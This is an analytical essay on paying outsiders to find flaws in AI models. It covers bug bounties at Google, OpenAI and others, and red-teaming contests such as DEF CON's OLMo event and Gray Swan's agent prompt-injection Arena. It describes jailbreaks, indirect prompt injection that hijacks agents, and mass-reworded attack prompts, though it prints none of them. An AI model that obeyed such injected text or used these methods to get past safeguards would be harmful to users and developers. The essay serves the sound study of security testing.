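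Other ways of paying for flaws divide the risk differently. A company that employs testers pays for their time even if they find nothing, whereas a bounty hunter who finds nothing has worked for free. Contest prizes usually come from a fixed pot over a fixed period, but a bounty stays open, so the company can't know in advance how many valid reports it will have to pay for. Exploit brokers buy vulnerabilities to resell them, often to governments, so the product's maker may never hear of them. Wang and colleagues note that brokers' offers tend to be orders of magnitude higher than bounties, though for a much narrower range of bugs. A broker would presumably have no use for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. For many model flaws, the developer is therefore the only likely buyer, and no rival offers push the bounty up.

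### Google's price rise of July 2024

A price change within one bounty programme is better evidence of what higher rewards achieve than a comparison between companies, because companies that pay more may also have better-known products or faster reviewers. In July 2024, Google raised the top reward in its main bounty for ordinary software from $31,337 to $101,010. The increase applied to its most sensitive systems, called Tier 0, while rewards for the least sensitive, Tier 3, stayed the same. Google had hardly changed these rewards since 2013. Wang and colleagues, who all had posts at Google, used its internal records to study what happened after the increase.

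Wang and colleagues counted distinct vulnerabilities, leaving out duplicates and the many reports that led to nothing. They combined the main bounty with a Cloud bounty that split off from it in October 2024 and paid similar amounts. Between January 2023 and December 2024, the two received 957 bugs from 487 researchers. For comparison, they used Google's bounties for abuse and for open-source software, whose payments had stayed about the same since 2022. These received 367 bugs from 199 researchers.

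The simplest method, an event study, compared the averages before and after the price rise. The main bounty received 35.4 bugs a month before and 48.3 after, a 37% increase. The comparison programmes' average rose by 11%, which could easily be due to chance.

A before-and-after comparison can mistake a steady upward trend for an effect of the price. Wang and colleagues therefore also used a regression discontinuity design, which looks for a sudden jump at the moment of the change. They fitted the equation

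*Y* = α + β₀*T* + β₁*D* + β₂*DT* + ε,

where *Y* is the number of bugs in a month, *T* counts the months from July 2024 (with negative numbers for earlier months), *D* is 0 before July and 1 from then on, and ε is random variation. In effect, the equation draws one straight line through the earlier months and another through the later ones. β₁ is the gap between the two lines in July 2024, and β₂ is the difference between their slopes. The slopes matter because a bug can take months to find, so extra effort may show up as a gradual climb.

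For all bugs, the estimated jump was ten a month, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of eight to a rise of 28, so the price rise may have had no effect on the total. For Tier 0 bugs, the estimated jump was 2.3 a month (p = 0.03). Google had previously received about one every three months. Wang and colleagues regard this as the closest they come to causal evidence. They found no statistically significant change in slope for any kind of bug.

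### How strongly supply responds to price

Elasticity of supply is the percentage change in quantity supplied divided by the percentage change in price. Doubling the price doubles the quantity if the elasticity is 1, but raises it by only 20% if the elasticity is 0.2.

Take "high-merit" bugs, those from reports that Google's reviewers had marked as exceptionally good. Google received 1.50 of these a month before the price rise and 4.67 afterwards, and its average payment for one went from $5,064 to $13,017. The elasticity is then:

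- Change in quantity: (4.67 − 1.50) / 1.50 = 211%
- Change in pay: (13,017 − 5,064) / 5,064 = 157%
- Elasticity: 211 / 157 = 1.34

| Kind of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Change in average pay | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | +177% | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | +230% | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit | 1.5 | 4.7 | +157% | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
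| Tier 0 | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | about +124% | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

The changes that Wang and colleagues report imply only about six Tier 0 bugs in the 18 months before the price rise and about 20 in the six months after it. With so few bugs, one or two more early finds would have changed the elasticity a great deal, which is why its interval is so wide. The interval for high-merit bugs includes values below 1, so their number may have risen no more than in proportion to pay.

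Tier describes the target of an attack, and severity describes the attack itself. Supply responded much more strongly at the top tier than at high severity, perhaps because hunters can choose a target in advance but often learn how severe a bug is only after finding it.

The price in these calculations is the average amount that Google paid, not the amount it advertised, and that average depends on which bugs people report. In the comparison programmes, the average rose by 76% although the price tables had not changed. Part of the 177% rise for all bugs probably also came from a larger share of expensive ones. If so, 0.21 understates how strongly the total responds to advertised prices.

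In the same data, Google's monthly payments, excluding grants and special events, rose from about $53,000 to about $202,000, or roughly $11,500 for each additional bug. That is expensive for a routine bug but cheap for one that would let an attacker into Google's most sensitive systems.

Some of the extra effort seems to have come from Tier 2, the middle of the price table, which fell from about 29% of all bugs to 14%. The share in Tier 3, where prices had stayed the same, did not fall. Wang and colleagues suggest that hunters may already find nearly all the easy bugs they can. Google still uses prices to steer hunters. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* that the company quadrupled the base rates for one class of Chrome flaw while undoing only part of an earlier cut.

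### Who responded to the higher prices

About as many newcomers joined each month after the price rise as before, but a small group of the later ones found far more bugs in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. Nobody in this group had moved from another Google programme. They may have already been more skilled, or worked harder because the pay was better. They may also have left another company's bounty, in which case Google's gain was partly that company's loss. Google's records don't show which of these explanations apply. Existing participants also found more Tier 0 and high-merit bugs than before.

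Wang and colleagues explain this pattern by dividing participants into two types. Professional researchers depend on bounties for much of their income and go where the pay is best. Incidental researchers hunt for bugs as a hobby or come across one while using a product. They need a payment large enough to make a report worth writing, but more money beyond that hardly affects them. Most participants are incidental, so raising bounties can improve the quality of the bugs a programme receives without attracting more people. If AI models are similar, higher bounties will bring in more skilled attackers but few of the ordinary users who notice bad advice.

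Other events in 2024 complicate the results. The launch of the Cloud bounty brought its own publicity, and Cloud bugs had made up about 40% of the main programme's total. When Wang and colleagues excluded Cloud bugs from the analysis, the rise in the overall count disappeared, but the rises in Tier 0 and high-merit bugs remained. They could not measure how many bugs Google's software contained at any time or rule out a change in brokers' offers, though they found no major price changes at rival bounties during the period. They ended the main analysis in December 2024 because rivals raised their prices in 2025 and many hunters took up AI tools.

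Little can be learned about honesty from these results, because the data exclude invalid reports. A price rise that attracted 13 more good bugs and 500 worthless reports a month would look the same as one that attracted only the good bugs. Reviewers also presumably knew about the new prices when they marked reports as high-merit, so some of the increase in high-merit reports could be due to more generous marking. It is also unclear how many of the extra bugs Google's own engineers would have found anyway.

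### OpenAI's security bounty

There seems to be no comparable study of a bounty for AI models, so the main evidence is what companies offer. OpenAI opened its security bounty in April 2023, offering $200 to $20,000 (ITPro, *OpenAI to pay up to $20k in rewards*). Hundreds of people signed up and found 14 flaws within 24 hours (Pringle, 2023, *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'*). By March 2026, OpenAI had paid for 409 vulnerabilities (Infosecurity Magazine). That is about 12 a month, a third of what Google's main programme received before it raised its rewards.

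In 2025, OpenAI raised its maximum bounty to $100,000 for exceptional critical findings and added bonuses for particular categories during limited periods (*Security on the Path to AGI*, 2025). In November 2026, it kept the highest base payment at $100,000 but raised the ranges for medium, high and critical findings, whose midpoints more than quadrupled on average (Pogorelec, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, 2026). A non-exceptional critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base payment of up to $30,000. For an exceptional critical flaw, bonuses can bring the total to $172,000.

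One of these bonuses is a multiplier for high-quality reports. OpenAI wants reliable proof that isolates the bug, shows when an attacker could exploit it and demonstrates its impact. Hunters can therefore earn more by providing better evidence, without exaggerating. The multiplier only partly offsets the pressure to hurry that the priority rule creates.

OpenAI also introduced five loyalty tiers, with larger bonuses at the higher ones. Like GitHub's VIP programme, they tie pay to past findings. Loyalty bonuses make most sense for professional researchers, who might otherwise leave when another company raises its bounties, but they do nothing for someone who only ever reports one flaw.

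The new prices also apply to reports still awaiting payment, and OpenAI agreed to top up bounties it had awarded in the previous 30 days. This is sensible because hunters who expect a price rise have less reason to hold back their findings if the company is known to pay the difference.

A payment from two months earlier shows how much a bounty can depend on its scope and on who judges the report. In *Hacking OpenAI*, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026) describe how their team at the security company Hacktron gained access to OpenAI employees' accounts and, through them, to OpenAI's internal code. OpenAI paid them $6,500. It explained that it was paying only for the flaw on its own side, because its bounty explicitly excluded the community forum they had gone through, which another company hosted. The exclusion would not have deterred a criminal, but OpenAI could hardly invite strangers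 to attack another company's servers.

### OpenAI's safety bounty

The Hacktron team had found flaws in the ordinary software around OpenAI's models. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a second bounty for abuse and safety problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities. Its top reward was $7,500, according to the journalist Tom Quinn, while the security bounty paid up to $100,000. Judging by the top rewards alone, a hunter who could do both kinds of work would choose safety only if it was more than 13 times as likely to succeed for the same effort.

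Much of the safety bounty concerns agents, which are AI systems that act for a user, for instance by browsing the web. OpenAI pays for:

- attacks in which outside text takes control of a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the user's data
- an agent that performs a forbidden action on OpenAI's website at scale
- other harmful actions by an agent, if the harm is plausible and material
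- leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, including information about how its models reason
- ways to evade account bans or controls on automated use.

The last two mainly protect OpenAI itself, so some of what the company pays for as safety is closer to protecting a business from theft and fraud than to protecting users from a model.

OpenAI pays for jailbreaks only in private campaigns, which require an application and cover particular harms, such as biological risk. Someone who finds a jailbreak between campaigns, or on a topic no campaign covers, cannot normally expect to be paid.

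### Google's AI bounty and other companies' terms

Google first set terms for AI flaws in its abuse bounty program. Under its criteria (Google, 2023), it would not pay for harmful answers already available online, help with things other tools could already do, or problems it already knew about. When Google opened a separate AI bounty in October 2025, its managers admitted that the scope had not always been clear, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

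Google's new terms, described in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, base the reward on the consequence of the attack and the importance of the product. An attack that changes a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 in a flagship product such as Gemini and up to $15,000 in a standard one such as AI Studio. Theft of sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in either and up to $10,000 in minor products. Multipliers can raise the maximum to $30,000. A single panel now compares the security and abuse rewards and pays the higher one, so hunters no longer lose money by choosing the wrong label.

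Google's bounties exclude prompt injections, jailbreaks and "alignment issues", meaning cases where a model does not behave as its developer intended. But a prompt injection that made Gemini alter a victim's data would presumably qualify, because Google pays for attacks that do this. A hunter who finds a prompt that works therefore has a strong reason to look for a way it could harm someone before reporting it.

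SecurityWeek reported that Google had paid just over $430,000 for AI flaws in the roughly two years between first setting terms for them and opening the new bounty. In 2024, Google paid $12 million across all its bounties. AI flaws therefore accounted for roughly 2% of its annual bounty payments, even though Google was adding AI to most of its major products.

Anthropic's public bounty also excludes jailbreaks, but the company has run other programmes for people who look for universal jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues see these programmes as a sign of optimism, since they make sense only if safeguards can improve with time and attention.

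Other companies' terms differ widely. Piao and colleagues' survey gives their position up to August 2025:

- Microsoft published a separate severity table for AI vulnerabilities and updated its AI terms more often than any other vendor, mostly to refine how it set rewards.
- Meta listed factors that would reduce a payment, such as limited access to internal systems.
- Amazon listed the AI products in scope but treated hallucinations as a matter of responsible use with no clear effect on security.
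- Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, told hunters that its list of eligible flaws was not exhaustive.
- Skyscanner, a travel company, gave hunters a sample query for testing its AI for bias.

Only 48 of the 264 vendors in the survey mentioned AI flaws, and 33 bounty programs published prices that covered them. Twenty of those 33 paid the same for AI flaws as for other vulnerabilities of equal severity. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary vulnerabilities, often because they counted their AI products as core assets, and four paid less. No vendor's top price for an AI flaw was higher than its top price for an ordinary vulnerability.

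The survey also counted how often policies included or excluded each kind of flaw:

| Kind of flaw | Policies that include it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data that should be off limits | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a company's model) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
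| Hallucination (false output presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors were most willing to pay for flaws that expose their customers' data or their own property. A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover AI flaws in practice. For example, the maker of the programming tool Cursor fixed a prompt injection flaw even though its policy didn't mention such flaws. Piao and colleagues classed 115 of the 264 vendors as silent in this way, 46 as proactive, and 103 as restrictive. Nearly all the restrictive vendors were classed that way because they had no reporting channel.

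### Whether scope decides which flaws people find

Critics of narrow scopes worry that hunters search only where companies pay, and so miss harmful or biased answers. Some evidence supports the first half of this concern. The bounty hunters Akgul and colleagues surveyed rated scope above expected reward when choosing a programme. Google's price rise also seems to have moved experienced hunters from one part of its price table to another, and hunters earn nothing for flaws that are out of scope.

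However, Google's elasticities can't predict how many jailbreak reports a new bounty would attract. They describe the effect of raising an existing bounty, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. Even a small first payment may also matter more than a much larger increase later, because hunters can infer from it that the company wants the report.

Piao and colleagues compared vendors' policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database that involved those vendors. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents, but only about 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. Model theft and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail, accounted for less than 10%, although Amazon, Microsoft and Meta gave them considerable attention in their policies. Most of the database comes from news reports and public submissions,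 so it probably over-represents newsworthy harms and may omit model thefts that were never publicized.

This mismatch seems to come more from bounties paying for the wrong things than from nobody finding the right ones. Somebody noticed each incident in the database, usually without any prospect of a bounty. The people who attacked chatbots in 2022 also found many jailbreaks before any company paid for them. A bounty might have changed whether the developer heard about those flaws first.

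Factors other than bounties also influence what specialists study. More than half of the academic papers on AI security and safety that Piao and colleagues examined dealt with technical attacks on models, such as extraction and adversarial examples. Academics don't normally depend on bounties, so they and the vendors may both have taken this focus from computer security. However, the papers came from four security conferences, which would favour technical topics.

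The history of vendors' policies offers a better test. Piao and colleagues dated 205 AI-related changes at 46 vendors between 2018 and 2025, more than half of which changed what was in scope. If vendors published monthly counts of reports by type, researchers could look for a jump at each change, as Wang and colleagues did at Google. Without those counts, scope most plausibly has a large effect on professional hunters and a small one on everybody else. Since professionals are the people most likely to measure a flaw carefully, even that partial effect could mean that fewer flaws are measured well.

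### Why companies exclude harmful and false output

In the policies that Piao and colleagues surveyed, vendors gave several reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight wanted more evidence of impact, and seven regarded the behaviour as normal for a language model. Five objected that it could not be reproduced consistently, four considered the risk low, and two said they could not patch it. Three broader objections underlie these reasons, about fixes, supply and the cost of triage.

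TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had excluded model safety problems from its bug bounty program because they lack a direct fix and require extensive research by specialists. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* similarly distinguish security vulnerabilities, which are loopholes that need closing, from abuse risks, which are "often inherent to product features" that the company should keep. In Google's view, a jailbreak also affects only the session of the user who wrote it, and complete prevention may be impossible.

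Piao and colleagues reply that these companies are selling products they admit they can never fully fix. They compare this with an old habit of the software industry, which the security researcher Ross Anderson summed up as "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version three". Even without a complete fix, a company can use a report to adjust a filter, decide who gets access, or warn users. OpenAI's private campaigns also show that it can judge and reward jailbreaks when it chooses the topic. The lack of a discrete fix therefore justifies limiting a jailbreak bounty but not refusing to offer one.

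The argument that a bad output affects only the user's own session is right for a rude joke, but it fails when the user intends to harm others. If a chatbot gives someone real help with a weapon, the victims are people who never used it. Google's 2023 criteria are more sensible here because they depend on whether the answer gives the user something that isn't already available elsewhere.

A more serious difficulty is that anyone can reword a jailbreak prompt indefinitely. Suppose a company paid $200, OpenAI's lowest bounty in 2023, for every prompt that produced a forbidden answer. A person who found a new wording every ten minutes would earn $1,200 an hour, and all six reports might reveal the same weakness. A bounty for universal jailbreaks largely avoids this, because the hunter must get past the safeguards on a whole set of questions. It still leaves out a jailbreak that works on only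 one very dangerous question. A company could cover that case by listing a few such questions privately and paying once for each weakness.

Triage takes a lot of work because a reviewer may have to run a prompt many times and then decide whether the answer is harmful, false or biased. Checking a claim about a drug interaction requires a pharmacist rather than a security engineer. Too many weak reports can also stop a bounty. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google's open-source programme, one of the two Wang and colleagues compared, stopped taking reports about its products in October 2026 for this reason.

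Google's alternative is a reporting function inside each AI product that lets users send details such as the model and the context. This works for ordinary users, who can report a bad answer while looking at it, but not for someone who has spent a week showing that the answers are systematically bad. That person also receives no money or credit for reporting this way.

Piao and colleagues want vendors at least to track harmful answers through dedicated channels and share data with outside researchers, but don't ask them to pay for every report. Longpre and colleagues go further by proposing flaw bounties. The two approaches could work together if companies paid for measured patterns and used report buttons for single answers. For example, a hunter could send a hiring model 200 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and report how often it preferred one group. The company would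 have one report to judge and could repeat the test itself, then run it on the next model to see whether the gap had closed. This would take the hunter much more work than a single jailbreak, so the bounty would have to be well above $200.

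## Prize contests and public red-teaming events

Unlike a bounty, a contest has a fixed period, a target the organiser chooses, judging rules that entrants know in advance, and a public result.

A contest's fixed period suits people who would never hunt for bounties regularly, such as a student with a free week, but it leaves little time for careful work. Having the organiser choose the target helps newcomers, who don't have to guess what a company will pay for, but it gives entrants no reason to look for flaws elsewhere. When entrants know the judging rules, they can work out what an attack is worth before trying it and pick whatever scores most for the least effort.

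Contests with public results attract people who don't expect to win. *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, by the blogger ndurner, describes a contest on one of OpenAI's open models that drew more than 600 submissions "despite slim odds of winning". Fifteen teams later presented their work, some in the evening or during a working day.

### Twitter's bias contest of 2021

In October 2020, Twitter users complained that the algorithm that cropped photo previews treated some people unfairly. Twitter confirmed this in its own tests, and in May 2021 it began showing standard photos uncropped. That summer it invited the public to look for harms its staff had missed. Rumman Chowdhury, who led its machine learning ethics team, had thought of the idea at the DEF CON hacker conference three years earlier, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open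 up its image cropping* (2021). Her team had only a few weeks to prepare.

Twitter accepted entries to its bias bounty challenge from 30 July to 6 August 2021 (*Algorithmic bias bounty challenge*, 2021). It supplied the cropping model and its code, and asked for measurements and qualitative evidence. Four judges scored the entries against a published rubric. *Twitter announces first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* lists prizes of $3,500, $1,000 and $500 for the top three entries, and another $1,000 each for the most innovative and most generalizable entries. An entrant with an original method could therefore win a prize without finding the worst harm.

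Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Lausanne, won first prize in Twitter's algorithmic bias bounty challenge. He used beauty filters to alter faces and showed that the cropping algorithm favoured slim, young ones with light or warm skin. *Twitter shares results of algorithmic bias bounty challenge* lists two runners-up. HALT AI, a Toronto start-up, found that the algorithm cropped out elderly and disabled people. Roya Pakzad, founder of Taraaz Research, found that it favoured Latin script over Arabic.

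The contest may not have reached far beyond the usual security researchers. Kulynych worked in a security and privacy laboratory, according to HotHardware's *Twitter Image Crop Algorithm Shows Racial, Age And Body Type Biases*, and every entrant needed a HackerOne account. The other two winners seem less like typical bounty hunters, but three winners are too few to show who else entered. In Tech Monitor's *Could bias bounty competitions tackle AI discrimination?*, Carly Kind of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, welcomed the prospect of "shifting the priorities of existing engineering/hacker communities". That would redirect people already in those communities, which is easier than recruiting new ones.

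The contest brought in flaws that Twitter's security bounty would have refused. Twitter warned that it would close any bias report sent to that bounty as "Not Applicable". HackerOne now deducts reputation points from users whose reports are closed with that label.

Twitter took little commercial risk, since it was already abandoning the algorithm, but it still deserves credit for openness. Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* notes that Chowdhury presented the results publicly at DEF CON and praised the entrants. The main complaint was that entrants had too little time. In *Could bug bounties help find biased algorithms?*, Kulynych said that future entrants would need longer "to put together a quality submission".

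### Bias contests since then

Twitter then helped sponsor the first contest run by Bias Buccaneers, a group set up to bring companies and researchers together to address algorithmic bias. Microsoft, Splunk and Oracle also took part. According to OECD OPSI, which collects examples of public-sector innovation, the group had "soft commitments" for at least two more contests in 2023.

The non-profit Humane Intelligence later announced ten bias bounties over a year, with support from Google's charitable arm. The first offered $10,000 in prizes and was open to all skill levels, but entrants had to build a model that predicts whether a prompt will lead a chatbot into factual error, bias or misdirection. People who have experienced discrimination but cannot program would struggle to enter, so a contest about social harm can still exclude many of those who know most about it.

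Prize money for bias contests has stayed small. In 2026, the biggest contest for attacks on AI agents offered 30 times as much as Humane Intelligence's first bounty.

### The OLMo event at DEF CON

At Generative Red Team 2, held at DEF CON in August 2024, participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The organisers had deliberately written claims about the model that it could not meet. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) reports that 495 people took part over two days, submitting 200 flaw reports and earning $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

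A report had to meet three criteria:

- Significance: the problem matters.
- Evidence: the data support the claim.
- Consistency: the behaviour contradicts the model's documentation.

The third criterion applied Cattell and colleagues' definition of a flaw. A panel from the Allen Institute and its partner, the UL Research Institutes, judged the reports, and volunteers helped entrants argue their case. According to McGregor and colleagues, each judgement was like a small peer review, so the panel made quick checks first and fully reviewed only the reports that passed them. It returned most reports at the first stage, usually because the entrant had shown one example of a known weakness rather than a systematic flaw.

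One entrant, a security engineer, first submitted single prompts that got harmful answers from the model, and was frustrated when the panel rejected them. During the first day, the panel introduced two payment levels, $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Entrants soon found they could mass-produce jailbreaks and earn $50 for each. By the end of the day, the panel had stopped paying for single jailbreaks.

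This annoyed the engineer again, but he talked to the panel, gathered broader evidence and won two $500 bounties, plus $1,000 for the best body of work. He made $2,350 in all, nearly a third of the money paid out, presumably including seven of the $50 bounties. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without those early payments. They recommend keeping a small reward for single examples, with a limit on how many a person can claim.

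If the panel made no other kinds of payment, between 20 and 110 reports earned money, and at most 12 of them earned $500. In two days, 495 people therefore documented perhaps a dozen flaws well.

### How to show that a flaw is systematic

Suppose a developer claims in its documentation that its filter stops 95% of harmful requests. An entrant who submits 20 requests that got through has not disproved the claim if they came from 400 attempts, because a 5% failure rate would let through about 20. If they came from 40 attempts, all disguised in the same way, the filter is failing half the time against that disguise and the documentation is wrong. Readers of the entrant's report need to know how many attempts the entrant made and how they were chosen.

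At DEF CON, the software recorded every prompt and answer, so entrants could not hide their failed attempts, as an ordinary bounty hunter can by working on a private account and sending only a few screenshots. Some entrants still misdescribed the data, and spot checks found several reports whose arguments did not match the recorded answers. McGregor and colleagues write that a commercial programme should bar people who send such reports.

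Entrants also had no way to label each answer as safe or unsafe, so they had to describe their judgements in ordinary text. The automatic scoring tools confused them too. McGregor and colleagues consider labelling the most valuable feature organisers could add. They also suggest publishing accepted reports during an event so that entrants can see what a good one looks like.

A policy researcher at the event showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice and sometimes invented facts when doing so. The documentation described the model as supporting all common uses, which could include legal advice, so the panel changed the documentation to rule out legal use. The change warns users who read the documentation, but the model would still have given the same bad advice.

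Few other entrants took this approach. Although they could report any contradiction of the documentation, most attacked the safety filter. An organiser who wants reports of bad advice must therefore do more than allow them, and may have to invite people who don't attend hacker conferences. The panel would then need more expertise. McGregor and colleagues suspect they could judge every report partly because the entrants were so alike.

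### Gray Swan's Arena

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs the largest series of contests. Its public platform, the Arena, opened in September 2024. The figures below come from Gray Swan for the first round, from *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) for the second, and from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) for a later one.

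| Round | Entrants | Attempts | Models | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September–October 2024 | 631 | 100,000 | 25 | $40,000 |
| March–April 2025 | almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | 22 | $171,800 |
| Late 2025 | 464 | 272,000 | 13 | $40,000 |

Entrants made about 62,000 successful attacks in the spring 2025 round and 8,648 in the later one, so sponsors paid roughly $3 to $5 in prizes for each. Google paid about $11,500 for each additional software bug, but the figures are hardly comparable because Gray Swan tells entrants exactly what to make the model do, and many of the successful attacks are near copies of each other.

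In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with a contest called Indirect Prompt Injection Black and $300,000 in prizes, its largest pool so far. In an indirect prompt injection, the injected text reaches the agent through something it reads during a task, such as a web page. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, lists Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI as sponsors. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week contest against "production agent harnesses", the software that companies put around a model to make it a working agent. Earlier rounds relied more on simulated settings.

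Fewer people can compete effectively now that the targets have shifted from chatbots to agents, because attacks on agents take more technical skill to set up. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the best performer on the original Arena was a Melbourne lawyer who happened to be good at tricking chatbots. The Arena's online community still has about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson said it would be shrinking if the company had not worked to keep people interested. The new platform therefore has beginners' challenges and training certificates, and the best entrants can be invited to do paid testing.

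Dziemian and colleagues found that the top 50 of 464 users in the late 2025 round accounted for about 88% of attempts, submissions and successes. That is an average of roughly 150 successful attacks for each of the 50 and two or three for each of the other 414. These figures measure activity, not winnings, but prize money usually depends on successes, and paying only the top places would concentrate it further.

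Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* sets out how the company divided the money in spring 2025:

| Prize for | Total | Paid to |
|---|---|---|
| Most successful attacks | $86,000 | The top 40 to 100 people on several rankings |
| Each successful attack | $45,000 | Everyone, in proportion to their successes |
| First to complete a week's tasks on one model | $25,800 | $300 each time |
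| Showing that a model refuses harmless requests | $10,000 | $500 each to 20 people |
| A newcomer's first success | $5,000 | $100 each to 50 people |

Half the prize money depended on participants' rankings, and nobody could collect less than $100. In Gray Swan's example, a successful attack earns $5, so a participant with no other winnings would need 20 to get paid. Smaller balances carried over to later contests, which gave beginners a reason to return.

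Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that helped judge the contest, also offered the top ten entrants fast-tracked job interviews. Croft writes in *Agent Red-Teaming* that Gray Swan has hired or contracted more than fourteen winners. A job may be worth far more to a skilled entrant than the prize.

### How scoring rules shape the attacks

In the spring 2025 contest, entrants scored one point for each task they completed on each model, no matter how many methods they found. This prevented the many reworded jailbreaks that the $50 bounties had caused at DEF CON. It also meant that entrants who had found one method gained nothing by showing a second for the same task and model, and did best by trying the first on every other model.

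Ties went to the faster entrant. One of the leaders Croft profiles tied for first place with 924 points but placed fourth on speed, so at least four people must have had that score. Since 924 is exactly 44 tasks times 21 models, they may well have completed every task on every model, leaving only speed to separate them. Another successful entrant said that the competition "was a race" and that his prompts were not best practice.

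Other organisers have used different rules:

- Fewest attempts. In a 2024 contest at SaTML, a machine learning security conference, teams tried to extract secrets that other teams' defences protected, and did better if they used fewer attempts. Such a rule discourages guessing, but also exploration. According to *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024), 163 teams registered and only 35 broke any defence.
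- Shortest prompt. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, and rivals could "steal" the prize with a shorter one. They wanted to encourage innovation, but a rival could also win by deleting a few words.
- Difficulty. Microsoft gave more points for harder levels in a prompt injection contest and used time only to break ties near the top. This works if the organiser can tell in advance which levels are hard.
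- Interest. For a small contest in 2025, described in Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33*, judges awarded four prizes of $250 to the attacks that impressed them most. A copied method would do badly under this rule, but entrants can't predict what the judges will like.

None of these rules pays directly for what a developer most needs, which is a weakness it did not know about. Counting successes can be particularly misleading. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 successful attacks, all written by one person, that differed by only a few words and worked on 21 of the 41 tasks and nine models. The organisers had removed exact duplicates, but these still counted as 63 successes. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, reports research in which agents trained on more attacks became easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection of attacks may hide repetition.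 A developer that pays by the number of successes could therefore spend more and end up with a weaker model.

### Whether contests measure a model's weakness

Organisers present contests as a way to measure safety as well as to find flaws. Gray Swan says in *Test Safety at Scale* that leading AI developers use its Arena to benchmark safety. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that fixed tests go out of date because real attackers keep adapting, and that human competitors resemble those attackers more closely.

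The usual measure is the attack success rate, the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. In the late 2025 round, the rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Entrants succeeded against Opus on 13 of 37 tasks and against Gemini on all 37.

These success rates depend on who is attacking and what counts as an attempt. Many unskilled attempts by beginners would make any model look safer. Dividing successes by attempts for the spring 2025 round gives 3.4%, but Zou and colleagues report an average success rate of 12.7%, presumably because they counted several attempts in one session as one.

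The conditions were also artificial. Entrants in the late 2025 round could see the conversation they were attacking and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which real attackers rarely do. The organisers asked companies to turn off extra filters, so the models lacked some of the protection that customers get. The organisers also judged each attack only once, although many failed when rerun on the same model. Dziemian and colleagues accept most of this. They call their rates an upper limit for single-step attacks and say nobody should read them as a measure of security in real use.

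The case for the ranking of the models is stronger. Each entrant saw the models under random false names, so nobody could deliberately go easy on one company. Most of the models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and attacks did not clearly succeed more often on the models with more attackers. The ranking also stayed much the same throughout the contest.

Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. This is stronger evidence than the contest scores because every model faced nearly the same attacks. However, the set included the attacks that had originally succeeded against each model, 344 for Gemini and only 44 for Opus, which somewhat widened the gap between those two.

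Anthropic proposed the contest and advised on its design, and its models performed best. The false names and automatic checks on the agents' actions made favouritism difficult, and staff from Meta, OpenAI and two government institutes also contributed. But a company that proposes a contest can influence which attacks it covers, and a model that resists hidden instructions may still be weak in other ways.

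A contest does not show how many weaknesses remain. Successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with attempts until the contest ended, so entrants would probably have found many more weaknesses if it had run longer.

### Techniques saved for later and flaws that score nothing

Regular rounds give entrants a reason to keep a good technique back. Once they use it, the developers receive the attack and can train the next model to resist it. Suppose that a technique would win a share of a $40,000 pool today, or the same share of a $300,000 pool next year. If *p* is the probability that it still works and nobody else has used it by then, an entrant does better to wait whenever

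*p* × 300,000 > 40,000,

that is, whenever *p* is above about 13%. Few entrants could have predicted such a large increase, and with equal pools it never pays to wait for money alone. A second technique for a task that the entrant has already completed is different, because it scores nothing now and costs nothing to save.

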